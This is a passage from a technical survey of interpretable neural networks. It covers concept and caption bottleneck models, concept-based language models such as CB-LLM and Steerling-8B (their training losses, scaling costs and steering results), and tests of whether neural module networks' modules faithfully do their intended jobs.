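A few human labels help a great deal. The last row of the table comes from a system in which experts annotated 340 images, less than 1% of the training set for shapes and 7% for birds. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts values from similar examples and estimates how uncertain each prediction is, extended their labels to images with similar CLIP embeddings. It also selected which concepts the experts should label next. On photographs of skin lesions, the system's concept AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.50 to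 0.57 for the label-free systems. For a medical model, collecting a few hundred expert labels looks much safer than relying on CLIP alone.

### Captions as the bottleneck

A fixed concept list may be the wrong format. Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, replace it with ordinary text. A vision-language model, used without further training, writes several captions for each picture when prompted for visible details such as colour, shape and markings. A filter replaces class names and broader category names with neutral words such as "the object". A text classifier, RoBERTa, then predicts the class from each caption, and the system averages the logits. With five captions per picture, it identified 76.9% of birds correctly. It compared less well with other systems on flowers, scoring 84.2% where several concept bottlenecks exceed 94%, although the systems use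 different underlying models.

Cagliyan and colleagues extract the concepts afterwards, by deleting each promising phrase from a caption and measuring how far the logit of the correct class falls. They then group similar phrases into a short list for each class. To test whether the phrases matter, they added the correct species' top phrase to each caption for the 20 bird species that the system most often got wrong. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 55.5%. This shows that changing the text can change the answer, but they used the correct answer to choose the phrase. Adding phrases from the wrong species as well would show whether the classifier uses the description as a whole or only responds to a phrase that it associates with one class.

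They describe the design as free of leakage by construction, because the classifier sees only words and its errors never influence the captions. This removes the incentive to leak that joint training creates, but Mahinpei and colleagues also found leakage in sequential models, where the encoder had no such incentive. A caption model that recognises a goldfinch could still describe it in wording characteristic of goldfinch captions after the filter has removed the name, and the classifier could learn that wording instead of the markings. The argument that the captions are leak-free rests on the design, without a measurement to confirm it.

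Caption-based models also lack the simple predictor of an ordinary bottleneck. A user can read and edit everything that reaches RoBERTa, but RoBERTa is a neural network with no readable weight for each phrase. The phrase lists are therefore post hoc explanations of the classifier, even though the classifier uses the captions themselves to produce its answer.

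## Can a large language model be built to predict through named concepts?

Six concepts were enough to sort emails, and 112 described the birds in a standard set of photographs. No such short list can cover open-ended text. A language model has to continue contracts, recipes, jokes and computer programs, choosing each token from tens of thousands. Many of these tokens are words like "of", which depend more on grammar than on any concept a reader would name. Any list will be incomplete, so a model that predicted from the listed concepts alone would write badly. Designs for language models therefore add a second channel for whatever the list omits. These designs share the main weakness of hybrid bottlenecks, because their predictions may depend mostly on the second channel.

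In 2023, Hewitt and colleagues introduced Backpack language models, an early attempt that, as Madsen and colleagues describe it, attaches several "sense vectors" to each token in place of named concepts. Nobody decides in advance what each vector should stand for, but a person can inspect the vectors afterwards and may find that one captures a particular meaning of a word.

### Bottlenecks for classifying text

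Classification is easier because a short list of concepts may cover the task. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) converts a pretrained language model into a concept bottleneck model, called a CB-LLM.

They first ask ChatGPT for concepts that are typical of each class. For an email filter, it might list "time pressure" under "fraudulent". A sentence embedding model then turns every concept *c* and every text *x* into a vector, and the dot product of the two is the concept score:

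S(*c*, *x*) = E(*c*) · E(*x*)

Scoring with embeddings is much faster than asking a language model about every pair of text and concept. Labeling DBpedia, a set of 560,000 encyclopedia entries, for its 476 concepts would take about 267 million queries. Embedding scoring took about 1.6 hours on the largest datasets, while a language model took 8.8 hours to label 1,000 texts.

A correction step then sets a score to zero if it is negative or if the concept belongs to a different class from the text. Sun and colleagues train the language model and a concept layer to reproduce the corrected scores. They then discard negative concept values, which could mean either that a concept is absent or that its opposite is present. Finally, they fit a linear predictor with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.

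The table shows accuracy in percent on four datasets. The baseline with labels from a language model used only 1,000 texts per dataset.

| Model | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | News topics | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM without correction | 90.1 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
| CB-LLM with correction | 94.1 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 99.3 |
| Labels from a language model | 92.7 | 95.3 | 89.7 | 98.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuned model | 94.6 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 99.2 |

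The bottleneck matches an ordinary model with the correction, but accuracy is about 3.6 percentage points lower on average without it. Sun and colleagues write that even the uncorrected version outperforms the baseline with language-model labels, but in their results it does so on only one of the four datasets.

The correction helps so much partly because it uses the answer the model is meant to predict. Suppose a genuine bank reminder urges the reader to act today. "Time pressure" is on the list for fraudulent emails, so the correction sets the reminder's time-pressure score to 0. The concept layer then learns to mark time pressure only in fraudulent emails. This leakage comes from the labels, and it would occur even if the concept layer were trained separately from the predictor.

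Sun and colleagues also asked people to rate whether the texts that activate a concept most strongly fit its name, and to judge which of two models explained a prediction better. They report an average rating 1.5 times that of earlier work. The first test is unlikely to catch the problem with the reminder. The mistakes are in texts where the concept should activate but doesn't, so every strongly activating text could still contain time pressure.

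### From classifying to writing

For text generation, Sun and colleagues add an unsupervised layer beside the layer of concept neurons, and the model predicts the next token from both. They use adversarial training to discourage the unsupervised layer from duplicating the concepts, since this duplication made earlier hybrids hard to correct. They train a small classifier to detect the concepts from the unsupervised layer, and they train that layer to make the classifier fail. A stronger classifier might still succeed, so the method reduces the duplication but does not prove that none remains.

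Sun and colleagues report that the resulting models perform as well as ordinary ones and that users can steer the text by setting concept neurons. They also built a chatbot that detects toxic questions and lets a user control how it responds. For tasks like these, a developer knows in advance the few concepts that matter. Their classification models used 208 to 476 concepts, far too few to describe everything a general language model writes about.

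### Atlas, a library of 33,732 concepts

Steerling-8B has a much longer list, which Guide Labs created because no suitable one existed. Madsen and colleagues describe how the company built this list, called Atlas, in three stages.

The team first cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks. A language model gave each chunk 10 to 15 free-form tags for things like its topic, purpose and tone, which produced about 14 million different tags. An algorithm then grouped similar tags, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", into 80,000 clusters. The team discarded about 17,000 clusters that a language model judged incoherent, had the model name and describe the rest, and merged near-duplicates. They then trained a smaller model to recognise the concepts and used it to label about 11 billion chunks of training data.

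Most of the library describes what a text is about. Science accounts for 38% of the concepts, and mathematics alone for more than 3,700. Only about 80 concepts cover tone, and 8 cover matters relevant to AI alignment. An auditor therefore has far fewer concepts for finding deception or flattery than for finding mathematics.

The concept names seem good, although the labelling of text with them is noisier. Nine people judged lists of words that are unusually common in text labelled with a given concept. They found that 55% of the lists formed a recognisable concept, 27% were borderline and 17% were incoherent. In a second round, covering 34 concepts, people rated how well different names fitted the words. Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other participants and 2.72 for the names of similar but different concepts. But a language model's ratings of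 how strongly the assigned concepts were present in new chunks averaged only 2.94, where 2 means "weakly" and 3 "moderately".

These checks concern the library and its labels. Whether the variables inside Steerling-8B match the names is a separate question.

### How the model splits a logit

Most language models write from left to right, but Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in blanks in text. To write, it starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills in the ones it is most confident about first. Because blanks are a normal input for this model, an analyst can validly test what happens when a word is missing.

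For each blank, the transformer computes a hidden state **h**. Small networks read **h** and give a strength between 0 and 1 to each of the 33,732 named concepts and to each of 101,196 unnamed ones, which the model discovers during training. If *k*ᵢ and *u*ⱼ are these strengths and **K**ᵢ and **U**ⱼ the concepts' fixed vectors, then

**k̂** = Σ *k*ᵢ**K**ᵢ

**û** = Σ *u*ⱼ**U**ⱼ

**ε** = **h** − **k̂** − **û**

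The residual **ε** is whatever remains of **h** after the model subtracts both kinds of concept. The model adds the three parts together and takes the dot product with the vector **w** of a possible token:

ℓ = **k̂** · **w** + **û** · **w** + **ε** · **w**

Suppose **h** is (3, 2) and the vector for "eviction" is (1, 1), so the logit for "eviction" is 5. With two named and two unnamed concepts, the logit might split like this.

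| Part | Strength × vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| "Tenancy law" | 0.8 × (1, 0.5) = (0.8, 0.4) | 1.2 |
| "Household budgets" | 0.4 × (0.5, −1) = (0.2, −0.4) | −0.2 |
| Unnamed concept A | 0.9 × (2, 1) = (1.8, 0.9) | 2.7 |
| Unnamed concept B | 0.3 × (1, 2) = (0.3, 0.6) | 0.9 |
| Residual | (−0.1, 0.5) | 0.4 |

The contributions add up to exactly 5 whatever the labels mean. If someone replaced the vector for "tenancy law" with a meaningless one, such as (−1, 3), its contribution would become 1.6. The residual would change to (1.5, −1.5) and contribute 0, so the total would still be 5. The exactness that Guide Labs emphasises comes from the arithmetic, so it is not evidence that "tenancy law" is the right name.

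The same arithmetic affects interventions. Setting "tenancy law" to 0 lowers the logit by 1.2 only if the residual keeps its old value. If the model recalculated the residual after the change, the new residual would add the 1.2 back.

A list of contributions also doesn't show why a concept was active. An earlier Guide Labs post, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), traces a concept's strength back to the words of the prompt. The method moves each word's vector in small steps from the vector for a blank to its actual value and averages the derivative of the concept's strength along the way. In the example, this could show that "landlord" increased the strength of "tenancy law". The method still treats the layers between the word and the concept as a black box.

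### What the training has to add

Since the three parts always add up to **h**, a model trained only to predict text could ignore its concepts entirely. Madsen and colleagues therefore train Steerling-8B with four losses, all with equal weight:

L = L_text + L_concept + L_rest + L_indep

The first is the usual loss for predicting the missing tokens. The second compares the named concepts with the Atlas labels. A label applies to a whole chunk, so the model combines the concept's strengths *k*ₜ at the different blanks into the probability that it appears at least once:

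*p* = 1 − Π(1 − *k*ₜ)

Strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 give a probability of 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.64. If the concept is labelled as present, the loss is −ln 0.64, or about 0.45. If there is no label, training pushes the probability towards 0, even if the labelling model missed a concept that was present.

Steerling-8B's average concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that it detects concepts well. In a test of the labelling model, chunks had about eight labels each. At that rate, a model that gave all 33,732 concepts the same tiny probability, without reading the text, would have a loss of about 0.0023. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the release announcement, reports a better measure, an AUROC of 0.962 for detecting the named concepts. That is strong performance, although the test measures agreement with Atlas labels.

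The third loss trains the unnamed part to match what the correct named concepts would leave over:

L_rest = ‖**û** − (**h** − **k̂**_true)‖²

If this succeeds completely, no residual remains, and the unnamed concepts represent everything the labels missed, as the side channel does in a hybrid model.

The fourth loss penalises linear correlation between the named and unnamed parts. Madsen and colleagues argue that this is the right kind of independence for a model whose logits are plain sums, because it keeps the two parts' contributions from overlapping. The parts can still share some information, as with the decorrelated concepts in the previous section.

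Two other measures make the model depend on its concepts. Residual dropout randomly switches off values in the residual so that the model cannot always rely on it. The dropout rate is 10% during the main training run. Teacher forcing replaces the named part the model predicted with the one the correct labels would give. It applies to every example at first, and the share falls to half over the first half of training. This is a compromise between independent and joint training.

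Teacher forcing greatly affects how well the labels fit. In smaller trial runs, Madsen and colleagues had a language model rate from 1 to 5 how well each concept's name fit the tokens that its vector promotes most. With teacher forcing held at 50%, this alignment score rose to about 3.7. When teacher forcing fell to zero, the score stalled near 2.6, although the model predicted text equally well. The split of the logit was exact in both cases, so checking only the sums and the accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

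### How much of a prediction has a name?

To measure whether predictions depend on concepts, Madsen and colleagues use a score called concept contribution:

(|**k̂** · **w**| + |**û** · **w**|) / (|**k̂** · **w**| + |**û** · **w**| + |**ε** · **w**|)

Steerling-8B scores 0.876, but the score counts unnamed concepts as well as named ones, so it doesn't mean that readable concepts explain nearly 88% of each prediction. In the "eviction" example, the score is (1.0 + 3.6) / 5.0 = 0.92, although the named concepts supply only a fifth of the logit. With the meaningless vector for "tenancy law", the score for this token would rise to 1, because the new residual happens to contribute nothing.

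The concept contribution score depends partly on the unnamed vectors. Steerling-8B builds all of these vectors from 256 shared directions to save memory. In one of the company's trial runs, a version with unrestricted unnamed vectors scored about 0.90, compared with 0.80 for the compressed version, although the list of named concepts was the same.

Madsen and colleagues report only the combined figure. The best available estimate for named concepts comes from *Can You See What's Inside?* by Morishige (2026), an engineer who tried the February release on his own computer. He found that named concepts made up 7% to 18% of the contribution for each token and that unnamed concepts made up most of the rest. This evidence is weak because it comes from a single six-word sentence and Morishige does not explain the calculation. If the figures are typical, roughly 70% to 80% of each prediction comes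 from concepts that have no label from Atlas, so Steerling-8B may do quite poorly on the coverage condition from the first section.

Morishige's sentence, "Python is a popular programming language", also shows how uneven the named part can be. At "popular", the strongest concept had a strength of 0.98 and promoted the words "popular" and "famous". At "Python", the strongest concept promoted terms about data types in code, such as "TypeInfo". A programmer can see the connection, but most readers would not expect this explanation.

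Guide Labs could reply that people can inspect the unnamed concepts and name them later. Its paper *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* compares named and unnamed concepts on a coherence score. Named concepts mostly score between 0.35 and 0.45 and unnamed ones between 0.20 and 0.30, with considerable overlap. Many unnamed concepts may therefore be understandable. But a name given after training needs the same checks as the label of a sparse autoencoder feature.

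A commenter in an online discussion titled *Steerling-8B* objects more broadly that training a model's internal values to match human labels could make it look interpretable even if those concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The causal part of this objection goes too far, because changing a concept's strength at the last step does change the logit by the stated amount. The objection is more convincing about what the concepts mean. Training rewards agreement with the labels, so that agreement is weaker evidence that the model works with these concepts than it would be in a model never trained to show it.

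### What the concepts cost

Ismail and colleagues described interpretability as a "fixed tax", a small loss in performance that does not grow as models get larger. Madsen and colleagues tested this idea with models of 10 million to 5 billion parameters. Some wrote from left to right and others by diffusion, each with and without the concept module. For each type, they fitted a curve to the lowest loss reached with a computing budget *C*:

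L = *a* *C*^α

If α is −0.060, ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by 10^−0.060, or 0.87. The researchers also estimated the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The ranges in brackets are 90% confidence intervals.

| Type of model | α | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Left to right, with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
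| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion, with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Taken literally, the curves imply that models with concepts improve faster as computing power grows. Madsen and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the smallest ones start with a handicap that shrinks as models grow. The concept module has about the same number of parts whatever the size of the model, so it makes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only about 4% in Steerling-8B. A different α also means that the gap between the two types changes with scale, so calling it "fixed" is misleading. The estimates of the remaining loss are too uncertain to say whether concepts raise or lower it.

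The experiment also covers a fairly narrow range of computing power. The budgets listed for models with concepts run from 10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 31, although Madsen and colleagues describe the range as three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, nearly 250 times the largest of these budgets. The fitted curve predicted a loss of 2.61 for it, and the actual loss was 2.72, which is a good prediction for such a large extrapolation. But measuring how much the concepts raise the loss at this size would require an identical model trained without them, and Madsen and colleagues do not report one.

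They also found that concept contribution, alignment with the names and the separation of named from unnamed concepts all improved with more computing power. Curves based on computing power alone explained between about half and three quarters of the variation in these measures. Steerling-8B's concept contribution was 0.876, slightly below the predicted 0.915, and its alignment was 3.77, slightly below the predicted 3.87. Its named and unnamed concepts were better separated than predicted.

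Steerling-8B is competitive with some older models of its size on standard benchmarks. The table shows average scores in percent. The base models continue text, and the tuned models have had further training to follow instructions.

| Model | Base, 7 benchmarks | Tuned, 6 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
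| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not reported |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so a gap is expected. But they date from 2023 to early 2025, and after instruction tuning Steerling-8B scores more than 20 points below the best of them. It is hard to tell how much of that gap is due to the concepts, because the training data also contained little mathematics or code, and the training schedule blanked out too much of the text late in the run. During training, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak.

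Training without the residual more clearly hurts performance. In one trial, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without it scored about 31% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, compared with 36% for a model that had it. Madsen and colleagues therefore kept the residual. This result is hard to reconcile with the earlier post by Ismail and colleagues, whose design had no residual and performed almost as well as ordinary models. Guide Labs reported in its release announcement that removing the residual from the finished Steerling-8B had only a small effect on several benchmarks, but that is a different test because the model had the residual throughout training.

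### Steering before and after mid-training

A model with built-in concepts should be easy to steer, because nobody has to search for a concept's direction. To amplify a concept, Madsen and colleagues add its vector to the hidden states at several layers before the concept module. Later layers then process the change, so the exact split of the logit does not predict the change's effect. The split is guaranteed to predict the effects only of changes made at the concept module itself.

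They tested 72 concepts in much the same way as AxBench, but with only two ratings from 0 to 2, one for the concept and one for quality. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two averages.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering after the main training run | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
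| Steering after mid-training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After the main training run, steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting but damaged the writing, so prompting did better overall. About a third of the concepts, mostly rarer ones, did not become active at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute both problems to a failure of validity. The model had never encountered an added concept vector in training, so it had not learned to respond to one.

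They addressed this during mid-training, a further training run on 150 billion tokens. In four short phases, they added a concept's vector at tokens that express the concept and trained the model with two extra losses. The first is −ln *k*, where *k* is the strength with which the model registers the concept. A strength of 0.05 gives a loss of about 3.0, while 0.9 gives about 0.1. The second loss falls as the model gives more probability to words typical of the concept. It directly trains the model to link names with words, so a high alignment score after mid-training is less surprising than one before it.

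A shorter trial separated the effect of these phases from that of the other changes. Mid-training without them raised the harmonic mean to 1.088, and adding them raised it to 1.189, with almost no effect on benchmarks. The full run ended at 1.148, just below the earlier result for prompting.

Even that figure is too high, because it combines averages over all the texts. Suppose one text scores 2 for the concept and 0 for quality, and another scores the reverse. Both averages are 1, so their harmonic mean is 1, even though each text fails on one measure. When Madsen and colleagues calculated the harmonic mean for each text first, the final model scored 0.963, up from 0.843. They don't report this figure for prompting.

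Steering can still change a single output markedly. Morishige asked the February release to complete a sentence about the most important thing to consider when renting an apartment. The model normally wrote about location, but it wrote about eviction and paying rent on time when Morishige turned up a concept for legal relations between landlords and tenants. When the concept's weight was 3 or more, the output became repeated tokens.

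Subtracting the vector for "academic and commercial publishing" to turn that concept down makes words about publishing less likely, but it also promotes words that point the opposite way, such as "problem" and "breakpoints". Madsen and colleagues therefore lower only the logits of words that the concept favours.

During mid-training, the team also put tighter constraints on the concept module. They raised residual dropout to 30%, ended teacher forcing and limited each prediction to the 32 strongest named and 128 strongest unnamed concepts, which makes an explanation much shorter. Concept contribution rose from 0.851 to 0.876 and alignment from 3.73 to 3.77. The MMLU score rose from 29.8% to 46.4%, and the score on a set of school mathematics problems from 14.0% to 44.4%, mainly because of better data and a gentler blanking schedule.

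Instruction tuning again raised concept contribution and alignment slightly, but the measure of overlap between named and unnamed concepts, where lower is better, nearly doubled from 1.546 to 2.863. Named and unnamed concepts are therefore hardest to tell apart in the version that people would talk to. Madsen and colleagues suggest that concepts may be harder to predict in a conversation, where the question and the answer can differ more than neighbouring passages of a document do.

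## How does a network made of modules answer a question, and do the modules do their jobs?

A list of concept contributions shows what went into a prediction, but answering some questions takes several steps. To answer "How many objects are right of the blue object?", a person finds the blue object, looks to its right and counts. A modular network is meant to do the same, with one module for each step.

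### Small networks that pass maps to each other

Jacob Andreas and colleagues introduced neural module networks in 2016. *Visual question answering* (2025), a survey of systems that answer questions about pictures, describes how they work. A language parser splits the question into sub-tasks, and the system assembles a network for that question from a stock of small networks called modules, each with a single job. Questions about dogs and questions about cars can use the same "find" module, with "dog" or "car" as its argument.

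Modules fit together only if they share a format. For pictures, the format is usually an attention map, a grid of numbers laid over the picture, with high numbers on the regions the next module should weight most. The table lists the main modules of Stack-NMN, a later version introduced in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2018).

| Module | Input, besides words from the question | Output |
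|---|---|---|
| Find | None | Map of where the named thing is |
| Transform ("relocate" in some systems) | One map | New map, such as the area to the right |
| And, Or | Two maps | The smaller or larger value in each square |
| Filter | One map | The And of that map and a new Find |
| Answer | One map | A score for each possible answer |
| Compare | Two maps | A score for each possible answer |

The program for the question above is Answer["how many"](Transform["right"](Find["blue"])), which runs from the inside out. Suppose the picture is a row of four squares, with a blue ball in the second and grey cubes in the third and fourth. Find might return (0, 0.9, 0.1, 0), Transform might then return (0, 0, 0.9, 0.8), and Answer would give "2" the highest score.

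Find computes its map as

*a* = conv₂(conv₁(*x*) ⊙ W*c*)

Here *x* is the grid of features an image network extracts from the picture, *c* is a vector for the relevant words, W holds learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. The two conv functions are small learned layers. The Answer module also receives the features *x*, weighted by the map, so it can get some information directly from the picture.

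### Learning the program as well as the modules

Andreas and colleagues relied on an existing parser. Later systems also learn to write the program. This is harder because a program either contains a module or doesn't, so training can't adjust that choice in small steps. Many systems instead use reinforcement learning, in which they sample a program, run it, and make it more likely if the answer was right. But the modules don't work at the start of training, so even the correct program usually gives a wrong answer. And as long as the programs are wrong, the modules have nothing consistent to learn.

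Developers often avoided this problem by supplying correct programs. They could do this with CLEVR, a dataset of 100,000 computer-generated pictures of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders. Each picture has ten questions, and software generated every question from a program, so the correct programs were already available. Some systems trained on 700,000 of them.

Stack-NMN makes the choice of module gradual. At each step, a controller gives every module a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The system runs all the modules and takes the weighted average of their results. If Find has a weight of 0.7 and gives a square 0.9, while Transform has a weight of 0.3 and gives it 0.1, the average is 0.66. If a higher value would have improved the answer, ordinary training raises the weight of Find. The maps sit on a stack, a memory in which the last item in is the first out. Each module takes its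 input from the top and puts its result back there, as functions in a program take arguments and return values.

Hu and colleagues compared this design with three earlier modular systems on CLEVR. The figures are accuracy in percent.

| System | With correct programs supplied | Without |
|---|---|---|
| N2NMN | 83.7 | 69.0 |
| PG+EE | 96.9 | Does not converge |
| TbD | 99.1 | Not supported |
| Stack-NMN | 96.5 | 93.0 |

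After training without programs, Stack-NMN put on average more than 98% of the weight on one module at each step. But when Hu and colleagues ran only the module with the most weight, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.0%, so at least 3 answers in 100 depended on modules that a trace showing only the top module would omit. People rated Stack-NMN's steps as clearer than those of a network without modules, but the steps could be clear and still misdescribe what the network did.

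### Counting red cubes with concept vectors

Mao and colleagues' Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner (NS-CL) combines concept embeddings with modular subroutines. It works with whole objects instead of grid squares, and its modules are fixed formulas instead of small networks. Training changes only how the system represents objects, its concept vectors, and how it turns questions into programs.

An object detector first draws a box around each object, and an image network turns the box and the surrounding scene into a vector *o*. For each attribute, such as colour or shape, a learned function *u* then maps *o* into a separate space, where the system compares it with concept vectors. The probability that object *i* is red is

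P(red) = σ((cos(*u*_colour(*o*ᵢ), **v**_red) − γ) / τ)

The constant γ is the similarity at which the probability is one half, and a smaller τ makes the change from "no" to "yes" sharper. Suppose γ is 0.2, τ is 0.1, and a picture shows a red cube, a red ball and a green cube. The network would answer "How many red cubes are there?" as follows, using similarities invented for this example.

| Object | Similarity to "red" | P(red) | Similarity to "cube" | P(cube) | After both filters |
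|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Red ball | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Green cube | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The program is Count(Filter[cube](Filter[red](Scene))). Scene gives every object a value of 1. Filter keeps the smaller of an object's current value and its probability of matching the concept. Count adds the resulting values, which gives 0.92 + 0.12 + 0.05 = 1.09, or 1 after rounding. Other modules are just as simple. For example, Exist returns the largest value in the set.

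These formulas let training use errors in the answer to correct the concepts. But suppose the recorded answer were 2. Training would then adjust the concepts to raise the total. Because Filter passes on only the smaller probability, this would raise the probability that the red ball is a cube and the probability that the green cube is red. One answer isn't enough to determine which object the system misread, so training needs many questions about many pictures.

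Mao and colleagues also train their model without supplied programs. During part of the training, they hold the visual part fixed, try every possible program for a question and keep those that give the right answer. Some of these programs are right only by luck. For example, "the red object left of the sphere" and "the red object left of the cube" may be the same object in one picture. A lucky program will fail on other pictures, so the parser gradually gives it a low probability. The training loss weights each program by that probability, further reducing the influence of the lucky ones.

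The order of the training examples matters a great deal. Training starts with short questions about scenes of three objects, then adds relations such as "left of", and ends with the full set of questions and up to ten objects. The visual part did no better than guessing when Mao and colleagues skipped the gradual increase in the number of objects, and joint training did not converge when they skipped the gradual increase in question complexity.

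### Results on CLEVR

The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of NS-CL, TbD and MAC. TbD needs the supplied programs. MAC is a network that works in several steps but has no modules with separate jobs.

| System | All training pictures | 10% of training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| TbD | 99.1 | 54.2 |
| MAC | 98.9 | 67.3 |
| NS-CL | 99.2 | 98.9 |

People scored 92.6% on the same kind of questions, and the original neural module network 72.1%. NS-CL needs so few pictures because it doesn't have to learn what filtering or counting is. Besides questions and answers, it relied on an object detector trained on 4,000 generated pictures with labelled boxes.

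CLEVR records the true properties of every object, so Mao and colleagues could check the concepts directly, and NS-CL classified each property with about 99% accuracy. The concepts also carried over to unfamiliar scenes. After training only on short programs and scenes with fewer than six objects, NS-CL scored 98.8% on scenes and questions of any size, while TbD fell from 98.8% to 91.9%. The parser had already trained on the full dataset, so this tests the concepts and modules but not the parsing of longer questions. In another test, NS-CL trained on 100 pictures that included purple, a color absent from its earlier training. It then answered 93.9% of questions about such pictures correctly, 6.1 points more than TbD.

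CLEVR is a favourable setting because its objects have only a handful of colours, shapes, materials and sizes. On questions about real photographs, NS-CL was only about as accurate as ordinary networks.

### Comparing module outputs with their intended jobs

The Count module in NS-CL can only add, but in most neural module networks the modules are themselves networks, which can learn to do something other than what their names suggest. Researchers had mostly checked for this by looking at a few examples until Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) measured it module by module in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*.

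In one example, a network must judge whether the sentence "All the dogs are black" is true of a pair of photographs. The program counts the dogs, counts the black dogs and compares the numbers. A basic network correctly answered "false" even though its find module had missed one of the dogs, so anyone reading the trace would see faulty evidence for a correct answer.

The sentence comes from NLVR2, a dataset of such true-or-false judgements. An object detector proposes boxes in the photographs, and each module gives every box a probability of belonging to the module's output. Experts drew the boxes that each module should have selected in 536 examples. Subramanian and colleagues supplied the correct programs, so any mistakes came from the modules and not from a parser.

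A box is selected if its probability is above 0.5, and it counts as correct if the area it shares with an expert's box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. Suppose there are three dogs, and the find module selects four boxes, two of which match different dogs. Precision is 2/4, recall is 2/3, and their harmonic mean, the F1 score, is 0.57. Even perfect modules would have an average F1 score of only 0.89, because the detector's boxes do not always fit the experts' boxes.

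| Version of the network | Accuracy (%) | F1, all modules | F1, find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-count | 71.2 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Sum-count | 68.4 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Graph-count | 69.6 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Graph-count, words without context | 67.3 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Graph-count, pre-trained modules | 69.6 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Graph-count, both changes | 68.7 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

Layer-count, the most accurate modular version, was also the least faithful. Its accuracy was only slightly below the 71.7% scored by a transformer without modules, but its intermediate steps were almost useless as an explanation.

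### Why modules stop doing their own jobs

The versions in the table differ mainly in how they count. Layer-count receives the boxes' visual features along with their probabilities, so it can recognise the dogs without relying much on find. In one picture, find gave most boxes meaningless probabilities, and the count module still returned the correct answer of three. Sum-count only adds up probabilities, as NS-CL does, so its total is right only if the earlier modules' outputs are correct or their errors cancel out. But twenty boxes with 5% probability each add one dog that isn't in the picture, and two overlapping boxes can count the same dog twice. Graph-count learns to ignore weak and overlapping boxes, using fewer than 300 adjustable values and no visual features. It recovered some of the lost accuracy.

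Training only on final answers is another cause, because "true" or "false" gives at most one bit of feedback on a chain of several steps. Subramanian and colleagues therefore pre-trained the find and filter modules on a different set of photographs, for which the researchers could tell which boxes were correct. This raised the F1 score from 0.28 to 0.36 with no loss of accuracy.

The third problem is that the transformer that encodes the sentence mixes information between words, so the vector for "car" in "red car" may already contain "red". The find module can then select only the red cars, which leaves nothing for the filter module to do. In a sentence about eating llamas, find selected none of the llamas in the picture, presumably because it would select only llamas that were eating. Blanking out the other words before computing the vector fixed this example.

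Together, the changes raised the F1 score from 0.11 to 0.47 and lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. That seems worthwhile if anyone intends to read the trace. Even so, the best version reached only about half of the possible 0.89, and scores varied widely around the average. The find module scored 0.71 for dogs, which are common in the dataset, but 0.22 for rolls of toilet paper and 0.05 for safety pins. The relocate module did not improve, scoring 0.27 in the least faithful version and 0.21 in the most faithful one. It often deals with small things, such as tongues and spots, that are hard to mark with a box.

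### The same test on text

Subramanian and colleagues ran a similar test on DROP, a set of questions about paragraphs, many of them reports of American football games. Here a module spreads a total probability of 1 over the words of the paragraph. For *N* passages that it should select, the measure of error is

*I* = −Σ log *P*(passage *s*)

where *P* is the probability on the words of that passage. Lower is better. If a module should select two passages and gives them 0.5 and 0.25, *I* is 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08 with natural logarithms. The best possible result, 0.5 on each, still gives 1.39, so the measure is useful for comparing models but has no single value that means "perfect".

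The researchers marked the correct module outputs for 215 questions. The answer score in the table is an F1 score out of 100.

| Version of the network | Answer score | Module error |
|---|---|---|
| No programs supplied, with "extract-answer" | 63.5 | 9.5 |
| No programs supplied, without "extract-answer" | 60.8 | 6.9 |
| Some programs supplied | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| Some programs and some module outputs supplied | 65.7 | 6.5 |

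The extract-answer module takes an answer from the paragraph without intermediate steps. It helps with questions that the other modules cannot express, but whenever the parser selects it, the other modules are not trained. Removing it made the remaining modules more faithful but lowered the score by 2.7 points.

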